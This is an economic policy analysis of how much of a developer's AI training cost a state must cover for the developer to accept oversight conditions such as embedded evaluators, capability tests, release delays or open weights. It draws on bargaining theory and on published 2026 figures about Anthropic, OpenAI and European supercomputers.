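In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. By mid-October, Anthropic had started to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic withholds user data, legal data and details of the models' architecture from them.

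If a state now offered Anthropic compute on condition that it host embedded evaluators, K for that condition would be close to zero. The company would bear only the cost of any differences from what it already does, for example if a ministry wanted to choose the evaluators itself or let them see the architecture.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but argued that they did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees about its own part. Its staff will see unreleased material, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as not comparable to employee-level access,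 and OpenAI decides whether they get more.

K for employee-level access depends on what OpenAI would do if it refused the state's compute, and outsiders can only estimate that. Let p be the probability that the company would keep the promise anyway. Then

expected K = (1 − p) × cost of keeping the promise

If full access would cost OpenAI $5 million more than the pilots, and there is a 60% chance that OpenAI would provide full access anyway, expected K is $2 million. An official who assumed OpenAI would keep its pledge would put K at zero, while one who ignored the pledge would put K at $5 million.

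Both companies also signed a White House accord in late September, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Signing was voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. If the pilots are enough to satisfy the accord, the accord gives little reason to expect OpenAI to go further.

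A contract also takes away a developer's freedom to change its mind. A developer that already does everything the contract requires will still count that loss in K if it thinks it may want to end its evaluators' access in two years.

### Reporting and capability tests

No dependable public price exists for dangerous-capability tests, stronger security for weights, publishing methods or releasing weights openly. The figures available for reporting and audits come from related work, so they need careful handling. Setting up a reporting procedure costs about the same for a small model as for a large one, but the compute used in tests tends to grow with the size of the training run. The cost of a late release or of open weights grows with the revenue at stake.

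In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that making a high-risk system comply with the EU AI Act would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. This is one of the few official estimates, but high-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, so it is for a different product. It also covers much more than incident reports.

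*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that put the Act's compliance costs at up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. The estimate predates the final Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. At 17%, compliance would cost $1.7 million on a $10 million project, nearly three times the German start-up cost. On a $1 billion project it would cost $170 million, which is far too much for paperwork, since the length of a report doesn't depend on how many chips the model used.

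*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an article from the American think tank AEI, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it tested whether ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with two sets of rules. Their estimates aren't evidence of what any company has paid.

A duty to report incidents should cost much less than full compliance with the Act. If one employee costs $300,000 a year and spends a third of their time on reports, the duty costs $100,000 a year. A serious incident would take more time, but the company would have to investigate it anyway.

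Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone do things like break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The developer pays for specialists and for the compute to run the tests. If testing takes 1% as much compute as training, that compute costs $100,000 for a $10 million training run and $10 million for a $1 billion run. The 1% is an assumption, and the true share depends heavily on how the state words the condition. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, told NPR that results vary more as testing moves from single models to systems and then to groups of agents. A developer can get a quote for a named list of tests but not for a duty to test for all serious risks, so under such a duty a cautious company will assume a high K and may refuse an offer that officials thought was generous.

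### Audits, embedded evaluators and security

Audits vary in scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for a deep inspection, which it recommends for the leading companies. Outsiders use non-public information to evaluate a developer's systems and practices and check its safety and security claims. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a narrower check on whether a company follows its own safety framework. The narrower check should be cheaper, because the company has already written down what the reviewers will test it against.

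Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, enough to employ more than 600 evaluators at $300,000 a person. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* noted that Accenture can also work for other developers. The investment is therefore not the price of an audit, since some of it will build a business that serves those developers too.

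The pilots give a better idea of the size of one assessment. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If each costs $25,000 a month, their time costs $600,000. The developer's own staff also have to set up access, answer questions and check the report for secrets. Anthropic has said that it had to provide significant science and engineering support for an early collaboration with METR. If the developer's staff work half as many hours as the evaluators and each cost $40,000 a month, their time adds $480,000.

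The developer may not have to pay the evaluators. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the compute and supplies devices and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but it has discussed pilots that METR and other nonprofits would run with their own resources, according to The Tribune. In the example, an unpaid team would reduce the developer's cost from about $1.1 million to $480,000 plus compute. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 announcement. A small start-up is less likely to get free evaluation, since a nonprofit that studies frontier risks has less reason to spend its donors' money on a modest model.

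Outside access also gives attackers another organisation to target. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer may still want evaluators to work on its premises and devices, as OpenAI has arranged with Transluce.

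Stronger security for model weights is harder to price because it affects the whole company. If a developer employs 100 researchers at $400,000 each and new access rules take up 3% of their time, the rules cost $1.2 million a year, before any spending on equipment or security staff. This cost grows with the workforce, even if the state pays for only one small training run.

Some developers would have improved their security later even without the offer. If a developer had planned a $5 million upgrade for next year and the state requires it now, K is only the cost of spending the money a year early, about $600,000 at 12% interest.

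### What a week's delay costs

Tests and audits become much more expensive if a developer has to hold back a finished model while it waits for the results. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, gives a sense of how much more. It was about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that outsiders had not verified the figure and that it was not a forecast.

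Dividing $81 billion by 52 gives $1.56 billion a week, but this is not the cost of a week's delay. Anthropic would go on selling its existing models during that week and would lose only the extra revenue that the new model would have earned:

weekly loss = annual revenue × extra share from the new model ÷ 52

That extra share is uncertain. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, but some of the growth must have come from new customers for existing models, so crediting one model with all of it gives a high estimate for a single release. The estimate may also be too high for the future, since Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that growth could slow sharply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz linked the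 third quarter's slower growth to a period when the company's models compared less well with its rivals'. This suggests that better models bring in sales, although he also mentioned claims that demand was seasonal.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Revenue lost per week | Loss if compute spending falls with sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $78 million | $32 million |
| 10% | $156 million | $64 million |
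| 45% | $701 million | $289 million |

The last column uses PYMNTS's figure that Anthropic earned $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, a company that loses a dollar of sales saves about 59 cents on compute. But EconoTimes reported that some of Anthropic's compute contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. It would probably save little in a single week, so its loss would be closer to the middle column. At 10%, one week would cost nearly as much as a year of Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture.

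The loss would be larger if customers signed long contracts with a rival during the delay, and smaller if they bought a week later. There is no loss if the tests finish before the model would have been ready for release. For example, a six-week assessment that starts eight weeks before launch causes no lost sales unless it finds a problem that takes time to fix.

A start-up has less revenue to lose. If its new model would bring in $5 million a year, a week's delay costs about $96,000. A ten-week delay costs nearly $1 million, about half of the $2 million of leverage in the earlier example of a $10 million run.

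### When disclosure is cheap

A disclosure document takes little work to write, but its contents may help a developer's rivals. A company that already publishes its research may need only a few days to adapt a paper for the ministry, while one that sells access to a secret model has to consider what rivals would do with the same paper. Anthropic says information about its compute and training is commercially sensitive, and gives this as one reason for sharing evidence with evaluators but not with the public.

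Suppose Anthropic publishes a training method that lets rivals match its new model two months sooner. If the model's advantage was worth 10% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $1.35 billion in sales. That is far more than the cost of writing the document, which two engineers could do in a month.

Disclosure harms a developer much less if only the state or an evaluator sees the information. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records laws, partly to protect trade secrets, as Skadden noted. In its pilot, OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the published report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. A ministry that wants to check a model's safety could ask for similar terms. If it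 also wanted other researchers to learn from the work, it would need to ask for more disclosure, which would do more harm to the company's competitive position.

Companies that keep their methods secret will still publish some technical results. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI released data on how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how poorly they predict text, had changed over time. How much disclosure harms a developer therefore depends on which facts the state wants and who will see them.

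Open weights are the most extreme form of disclosure because the developer can't take them back. Uploading the file costs almost nothing, so nearly all of K is lost sales. Suppose a start-up earns $10 million a year from access to its model and keeps $4 million after running costs. If publication halves its sales for two years, it loses $4 million. If publication ends its sales for three years, it loses $12 million, which is more than the value of free compute for a $10 million run. A company that earns its money from consulting or adapting models for customers might lose very little.

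The state can't easily check a developer's forecast of its losses. The developer knows its customers better than a ministry does and has an incentive to exaggerate if it hopes for a larger subsidy. Past sales, signed contracts and the prices of similar open models would help officials judge whether the forecast is plausible.

### Benefits that lower K

Some conditions also benefit the developer, and K should be net of that benefit. Free testing is worth what the developer would have paid for it. If an unpaid team supplies $600,000 of expert work for which the developer would have paid only $200,000, K falls by $200,000.

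OpenAI's pilots suggest that outside experts can be useful to the company itself. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That price would have covered the whole company and its future work, so it isn't a measure of what one assessment is worth, but it suggests that OpenAI wants this kind of expertise for more than public accountability.

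Testing may also prevent an expensive failure. California has sued OpenAI over incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. An assessment that reduces the chance of a $100 million loss by one percentage point would be worth $1 million to the developer. Even that reduction may be optimistic, since tests often can't predict how a system will behave in the real world, according to researchers who spoke to NPR.

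The evidence on customer trust is indirect. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So the company believes that safety failures reduce sales, but customers won't necessarily pay more for an audited model. The warning also suggests why developers may spend too little on testing. Preventing a failure that would damage the whole industry benefits competitors too, but a company counts only its own share of that benefit when it calculates K. A comparison of sales before and after an audit, or a contract that a customer signed only because of an audit, would be better evidence of a private benefit.

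### Adding the costs together

Suppose a state asks for incident reports, capability tests and a four-month assessment by unpaid evaluators, and the process delays release by two weeks. The table uses the assumptions above to estimate the costs for a start-up and a frontier developer, including the cost of anything they would do anyway.

| | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the training run | $10 million | $1 billion |
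| Extra yearly revenue from the model | $5 million | $8.1 billion |
| Reporting and staff time | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Compute for tests | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| Two weeks' delay | $0.2 million | $312 million |
| Total | $0.9 million | $322 million |
| Total as a share of the training run | 9% | 32% |

Staff costs would probably be higher at the larger company, but not by enough to affect the result. Two-thirds of the start-up's cost is reporting and staff time, which a ministry could reduce by providing a standard form or paying for a compliance officer. Almost all of the frontier developer's cost comes from the delay. If the evaluators could start early enough to finish before the planned release, the developer's total cost would fall from $322 million to about $11 million, or 1% of the cost of the training run.

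## What share of training costs must the state cover?

The threshold share is f + K/C, where f is friction, K is the cost of the conditions, and C is the compute bill. Three hypothetical developers illustrate how widely this share varies: a small firm with a $2 million compute bill, a national developer that uses 4,000 H100s for six months, and a frontier developer whose training run costs $1 billion. The state offers each either a light or a heavy package of conditions.

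The national developer is about the size of Sarvam. Its chips supply 17.5 million GPU-hours, which cost $48 million at the October market price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. As in the earlier examples, friction is assumed to be 10% of the bill for all three developers.

The light package consists of incident reports and dangerous-capability tests by unpaid outside evaluators. It costs the developer $0.6 million in staff time, plus test compute worth 1% of the training bill. Both figures are assumptions taken from the estimates of what conditions cost.

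The heavy package adds open weights. If publishing the weights halves the model's sales for two years, the developer loses the equivalent of one year's sales. It also stops paying to serve those customers, so its net loss is only part of that revenue. For the frontier developer that part is 66%, the share of revenue Anthropic had left in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

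| | Small firm | National developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill (C) | $2 million (assumed) | $48 million | $1 billion (assumed) |
| Yearly sales that depend on the model | $2 million (assumed) | $20 million (assumed) | $8.1 billion (assumed to be 10% of Anthropic's run rate) |
| Part of those sales kept after costs | 40% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 66% |
| Cost of the light package | $0.62 million | $1.08 million | $10.6 million |
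| Cost of the heavy package | $1.42 million | $9.08 million | $5.4 billion |
| **Threshold, light package** | **41%** | **12%** | **11%** |
| **Threshold, heavy package** | **81%** | **29%** | **about 550%** |

### What a frontier run costs

The $1 billion is a guess, but published figures suggest it is about the right size. Denain and Wu attribute roughly $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending to the final runs of all the models it released, including GPT-4.5. For Anthropic, Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's stock market filing that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. The filing doesn't break that sum down, but if final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of it, the lowest and highest shares Denain and Wu found, they cost $570 million to $1.3 billion.

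Anthropic released several models in those months, so $1 billion may be too high for one of them. But the company's spending on all compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The state's offer saves such a company money only if it replaces compute that the company could stop paying for. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum sum whether or not it uses their capacity, so replacing that capacity with public compute would save it nothing. Replacing short-term compute would save it more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such compute in the third quarter and said it cost significantly more than comparable compute under long contracts. If short-term compute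 costs 50% more, the $1 billion run would cost $1.5 billion, and the threshold for open weights would fall from about 550% to about 370%.

### Why the thresholds differ

The cost of the conditions has three parts: a fixed sum F, a share t of the compute bill for tests, and lost profit, which is yearly sales R times the part m that the developer would have kept. Dividing each by C gives

threshold = f + t + F/C + mR/C

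The light package causes no lost sales, so the last term is zero. The $0.6 million of staff time is 30% of the small firm's bill, a little over 1% of the national developer's and 0.06% of the frontier developer's, so the small firm needs a much larger share for the same reports and tests.

Small changes in the terms can therefore have a large effect on a small firm's threshold. If the state wanted only incident reports, which would cost the firm $100,000, the threshold would fall from 41% to 15%. If the firm had to pay the evaluators $600,000 for their time, it would rise from 41% to 71%. The same payment would raise the national developer's threshold by about one percentage point.

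For the frontier developer, nearly all of the 11% covers the cost of moving to a public machine. Moving a $1 billion run costs $100 million in delays and code changes, while the light package costs $10.6 million. A state that wanted only reports and tests could pay the company $11 million in cash and leave the run where it is. It might be able to pay less, because a company of this size already has to do much of the work under European, Californian and soon New York law.

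If the state requires open weights, the share it must cover depends on how much the developer sells per dollar it spends on compute. Annual sales per dollar of compute are $1 for the small firm, 42 cents for the national developer and $8.10 for the frontier developer. A larger training run doesn't reduce this share if sales grow in proportion. The frontier developer's threshold is 550%, so it would refuse free compute for the run unless the state added about $4.5 billion in cash.

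That estimate could be wrong in either direction. If customers could get the newest model free, they might also stop paying for the company's older ones, a loss the calculation doesn't include. But many customers might keep paying for a reliable service instead of running the model themselves, in which case sales would fall by less than half.

A small firm can also have a threshold above 100%. If its $2 million model brought in $10 million a year instead of $2 million, the heavy package would cost it $4.6 million and the threshold would be 241%. Being short of cash lowers the threshold, because the lost sales come later. If a dollar now is worth two later dollars to a small firm, it would accept the heavy package at 61% instead of 81%.

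The share the state must cover also depends on the price of renting chips. H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to Ornn Data figures that Asianet Newsable reported. Without that rise, the $2.74 rate would have been about $2.03, the national developer's run would have cost $36 million, and its threshold for the heavy package would have been 35%, not 29%. The threshold falls as compute gets more expensive because the same conditions take up a smaller share of the bill. The state still pays more in total at the higher price, $13.9 million instead of $12.5 million.

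### How long a delay can a state ask for?

A state might instead ask developers to delay releasing a finished model until evaluators complete their work. Each week of delay costs the developer an average week's sales of the model and saves almost nothing on compute.

Adding a two-week delay to the light package raises the threshold from 41% to 45% for the small firm, from 12% to 14% for the national developer, and from 11% to 42% for the frontier developer. The frontier developer loses $156 million a week, or almost 16% of the cost of the run, so after a little under six weeks even free compute would no longer make up for the wait. The small firm would reach that point after about 31 weeks, and the national developer after about two years.

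The $156 million a week is based on run-rate revenue. Rijo reported that Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, and a tenth of that is $130 million a week. With that figure, the company could wait just under seven weeks instead of just under six. The assumption that the new model accounts for a tenth of revenue affects the result far more. At 5%, the company could wait about 11 weeks, and at 45%, about nine days.

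Only the delay that the state adds should count toward its share of training costs, because a company may delay a model anyway. Anthropic, for example, put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If a company would hold back a finished model for three weeks on its own, a condition that it wait five weeks adds only two weeks of delay.

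### The final run or all the research

The percentage a state must cover also depends heavily on whether C is the cost of the final training run or of all the research behind it.

Suppose the frontier developer's $1 billion pays only for the final run, and that final runs take 9.6% of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024. All its research compute then costs $10.4 billion. The conditions cost the same as before, so using this larger bill as C lowers the threshold for open weights from about 550% to 61%. But the amount the state must pay rises from $5.5 billion (550% of $1 billion) to $6.4 billion (61% of $10.4 billion), because the company moves about ten times as much work to public machines, with ten times the friction.

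The national developer's six months on 4,000 chips would probably include experiments. If only 22.6% of its $48 million went to the final run, as at MiniMax, that run would cost $10.8 million. A state that covered only the final run would have to pay 90% of that run's cost to get open weights, compared with 29% of the cost of the whole project.

A ministry would do better to ask each applicant for its project budget than to apply a standard ratio, because it is hard to know which ratio fits a given company. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can copy what worked for the leaders and should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to settle the question, and they note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the split in dollars differs from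 the split in FLOP.

### How much can a state physically supply?

A state that is willing to cover a large share of training costs may not have enough chips to do so. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers its winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. Most of EuroHPC's capacity is in four supercomputers. Their chip counts come from *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Because the chips differ in speed, the table converts them into H100 equivalents using the manufacturers' peak speeds for AI arithmetic.

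| Supercomputer | Chips | Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,536 GH200 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 23,536 |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 4,480 |
| LUMI (Finland) | 11,912 MI250X | about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,600 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 A100 | about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,400 |
| Total | 53,752 | | about 37,000 |

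EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the network, gives a similar figure of about 24,000 chips for JUPITER. Including the network's smaller machines would raise the total by a few per cent.

The award of 2.5% is therefore equivalent to about 925 H100s. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so at 25% utilisation they would perform

925 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 31.5 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 15% utilisation the result is 4 × 10²⁴, and at 35% it is 10²⁵. It would also be about 10²⁵ at 25% utilisation if EuroHPC counted chips instead of speed and gave the winner JUPITER chips equal to 2.5% of the 53,752 total. The winner's model would therefore probably fall just short of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the state wanted the safety tests that the Act requires above that threshold, the state would have to write them into the contract, and their cost would count in K.

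The European Commission's competition calls for a model with at least 400 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. If every parameter were active for every token, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train on about 3 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, calls for 8 trillion. The Commission's call suggests a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active at a time. With 40 billion active, the same compute would cover about 30 trillion tokens. This assumes the winner spends no compute on experiments. If it divided its compute as MiniMax did, less than a quarter would be left for the final run.

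The European award would cover very little of a frontier training run. It provides 8.1 million GPU-hours, worth about $22 million at $2.74 an hour. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024, which at $2 an hour would have bought 250 million GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 25% utilisation. The award is about 3% of those GPU-hours, though it would be a larger share of any single run because the $500 million covers several models.

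There are no reliable estimates of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026. Earlier models are an uncertain guide, because GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expects training runs to start growing again. The award can also be compared with the chips a company has. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, with about half of that computing power used for research and training. The award is about a thousandth of the research and training share.

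The $1 billion run would take 365 million GPU-hours, or a year on about 42,000 H100s. The four European supercomputers together are equivalent to 37,000 H100s. Even if the EU closed them to all scientists for a year, it couldn't supply the whole run.

A frontier developer could still use the award for side experiments. Friction would then apply only to the work the developer moved, so the award would be worth about $20 million after friction. That is enough to pay for the light package and leave $9 million, which would compensate the developer for about ten hours of delay at $156 million a week.

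A state can cover the required share of a smaller developer's training costs. The European award would supply 46% of the national developer's GPU-hours for free, well above the developer's thresholds of 12% and 29%. India made enough chips available to Sarvam for a whole project of this size, though not for free. For the small firm, an ordinary grant can be enough. A quarter of the 8 million GPU-hours in the earlier European competition that LUMI described, converted into H100 hours, is worth about $1.9 million, which is nearly the firm's entire bill.

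### Ranges by developer and condition

Many of the inputs are assumptions, so a range is more useful than a single threshold. The low end of each range below uses 5% friction and half the estimated cost of the conditions. The high end uses 20% friction and double the estimated cost.

| | Reports and tests | With a two-week delay | With open weights instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 20–80% | 20–90% | 40–160% |
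| National developer | 6–25% | 7–28% | 15–60% |
| Frontier developer | 6–22% | 20–85% | 270–1,100% |

The open-weights column applies to developers that would otherwise keep their weights private, and the range in the first column applies to those that would publish them anyway.

A government that announces one percentage for everyone will pay some developers too much and others too little. At India's 40%, with the original estimates of cost and friction, the small firm would refuse reports and tests because accepting them would leave it $20,000 worse off. The national developer would accept them and be $13 million better off, and it would agree to open weights as well. The frontier developer would accept reports and tests but refuse the two-week delay, and the state would pay it $400 million for meeting conditions that cost the developer $11 million.

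## How strict can the conditions be when either side can walk away?

At India's 40% subsidy, the national developer would be $13 million better off after meeting the light package of conditions. The state could therefore ask for more, but the acceptance test doesn't determine how much of the $13 million it would get. The state's share depends on how the two sides reach a deal and what each can do in the meantime.

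### Final offers

If officials made a posted offer, which the developer can't negotiate, and knew the developer's costs exactly, they could add conditions costing it just under $13 million and it would still accept. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), reports that in theoretical models where only one side makes offers, that side has all the bargaining power.

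Officials never know the costs exactly. Suppose they know only that the room for further conditions is between zero and $20 million, with every amount equally likely. The current deal is worth $10 million to the state, and each dollar that further conditions cost the developer adds a dollar to that value.

| Cost of the further conditions | Chance that the developer accepts | Average value to the state |
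|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10 million |
| $5 million | 75% | $11.3 million |
| $10 million | 50% | $10 million |
| $15 million | 25% | $6.3 million |

If the state asks for $10 million, the average amount of room, it does no better than by asking for nothing, because half the time it loses the whole deal. Its best demand is $5 million. More generally, if the existing deal is worth G to the state, in millions of dollars, the best further demand is (20 − G)/2. If G is 20 or more, the state should demand nothing further, because it would lose too much if the other side refused.

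Lawyers face the same problem when they settle a dispute. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, notes that someone who doesn't know the least the other side will accept may offer more than their estimate of it, to reduce the risk of refusal.

The developer must also believe that the offer is final. The survey by Binmore and colleagues follows the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting most such claims, since the other side can ignore an ultimatum that its maker would regret carrying out. A government programme's claim is more credible if it publishes one set of terms for everyone, because a concession to one applicant would lead the others to ask for the same. Canada's rule against renegotiation is easier to believe for that reason. But a minister who needs one company to build a national model would probably negotiate if that company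 refused the offer.

### Negotiating over the gain

Suppose free public compute with no conditions is worth $20 million to a developer, compared with having no compute. The state has already paid for the machines and has no other use for them. If every dollar that conditions cost the developer is worth a dollar to the state, the two sides have a joint gain of $20 million to divide, and stricter conditions give the state more of it. The developer also has a private alternative worth $6 million, again compared with having no compute.

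The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two rational bargainers would choose the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(developer's payoff − its disagreement payoff) × (state's payoff − its disagreement payoff)

A side's disagreement payoff is what it receives while there is no deal. Nash derived the formula from four assumptions: the bargainers waste nothing, two sides in identical positions get the same payoff, the units used to measure each side's payoff don't affect the deal, and removing a deal that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

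If the developer's disagreement payoff is $6 million and the state's is zero, splitting the $20 million equally makes the product of their gains over disagreement (10 − 6) × 10 = 40. Giving the developer $13 million raises the product to its maximum, 7 × 7 = 49. Each side then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining $14 million, so the developer would accept conditions that cost it $7 million. If the state could have made a final offer, it could have imposed conditions costing the developer up to $14 million.

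A state that negotiates may still do better than one that posts fixed terms, because the two sides can look for cheaper conditions. If publishing the weights would cost the developer $5 million and be worth $2 million to the state, while sharing confidential test results would cost $1 million and be worth $4 million, both sides gain by replacing the first condition with the second.

Nash's formula gives an outcome without describing the talks. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed talks in which the two sides take turns to make offers, and every refusal delays the deal. Leave the private alternative aside for a moment, and suppose each round of delay makes the deal worth 10% less to both sides. Whoever makes an offer and keeps x must leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making the next offer itself, which is 0.9x. So

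20 − x = 0.9x

and x is about 10.5. If the rounds are very short, it hardly matters who goes first, and each side gets about 10.

When one side finds waiting more expensive, it gets less. With very short rounds,

developer's share = state's loss rate ÷ (developer's loss rate + state's loss rate)

If a start-up is running out of cash, each month of delay may reduce the deal's value by 3% for the start-up but only 1% for the state. In that case, the start-up gets a quarter of the gain, or $5 million, and the state can make it accept conditions costing $15 million. If the developer is patient and the minister faces an election, the loss rates might be reversed, and the state could then impose conditions costing the developer only $5 million.

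These results depend on how each side loses from delay. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, if each side instead pays a fixed sum for every round of delay, the side with the lower cost gets almost the whole gain, even if the difference is small. A start-up paying a team of engineers to wait would get very little of the gain when bargaining with a ministry whose officials are paid anyway. Real negotiations rarely end so unevenly, so the loss-rate formula is probably the better guide, but both give only rough estimates.

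*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected Rubinstein's approach to Nash's. It compared two pressures on the sides to agree, delay and the risk that talks collapse. In both cases, the deal approaches Nash's solution as the pressure becomes very small. The difficulty is choosing which disagreement payoff to use in the formula.

### When using the alternative means leaving the talks

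The developer got $13 million in Nash's formula because the calculation counted its $6 million alternative as available during the talks. Wickelgren shows why this matters with the example of a house sale. The owner can live in the house while she bargains with a buyer, so the benefit of living there is part of her disagreement payoff. A rival buyer's money is not, because she can collect it only by ending the talks with the first buyer.

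An alternative that requires leaving affects the deal only if it is worth more than the bargainer would otherwise get. Economists call this the outside-option principle. If the developer expects $10 million from the talks, it would lose $4 million by leaving for an alternative worth $6 million. The state knows this and can ignore a threat to leave, so the developer gets $10 million, just as it would with no alternative. If the alternative is worth $14 million, the threat is credible and the state has to offer $14 million, but it doesn't have to offer more.

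The developer's payoff, out of a joint gain of $20 million, is therefore:

| | Alternative worth $6 million | Alternative worth $14 million |
|---|---|---|
| The state makes a final offer | $6 million | $14 million |
| They negotiate, and the developer must leave to use the alternative | $10 million | $14 million |
| They negotiate, and the developer uses the alternative during the talks | $13 million | $17 million |

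The state gets whatever the developer doesn't keep. If the developer's alternative is worth $6 million, the conditions can cost it $14 million, $10 million or $7 million, depending on the kind of talks. An official who treated every alternative as a disagreement payoff would sometimes settle for $7 million of conditions when $10 million was available.

The same principle protects the state if it has its own outside option. If the two sides' outside options are together worth more than $20 million, no deal can satisfy both.

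### Do people bargain this way?

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside-option principle against the common practice of treating an outside option as a disagreement payoff. The subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory. Under the common practice, a bargainer should get the value of the outside option plus half of what is left ("split-the-difference"), which is $13 million in the example above. Under the outside-option principle ("deal-me-out"), the bargainer should get $10 million. According to Wickelgren, the outside-option principle predicted the results much better.

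The students may simply have liked equal shares. When the alternative is worth less than half the total, fairness and the outside-option principle both predict an even split. Their predictions differ when the alternative is worth $14 million, because a fair-minded state would want to divide the money equally but the developer would do better by leaving. Wickelgren argues that a concern for fairness is no reason to prefer split-the-difference, because that rule usually leads to less equal deals.

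Later experiments give some support to the principle. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) studied informal deals between people who want to be honest but are tempted to break their word. A version of deal-me-out adjusted for those temptations performed best of the four models tested.

People may also make too little use of a strong position. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs instead of assigning them. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. Even so, the subjects' deals responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts. If developers behave similarly, one with a disagreement payoff of $6 million would get between $10 million and $13 million. A large company with experienced negotiators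 would probably get closer to $13 million than a student would.

### Rented chips and exclusive contracts

A developer that rents chips by the month and keeps training during the talks has a disagreement payoff. If a cloud company will supply it only under a long exclusive contract, the developer has an outside option instead. It gets nothing from the contract until it signs, and signing rules out using the public machines.

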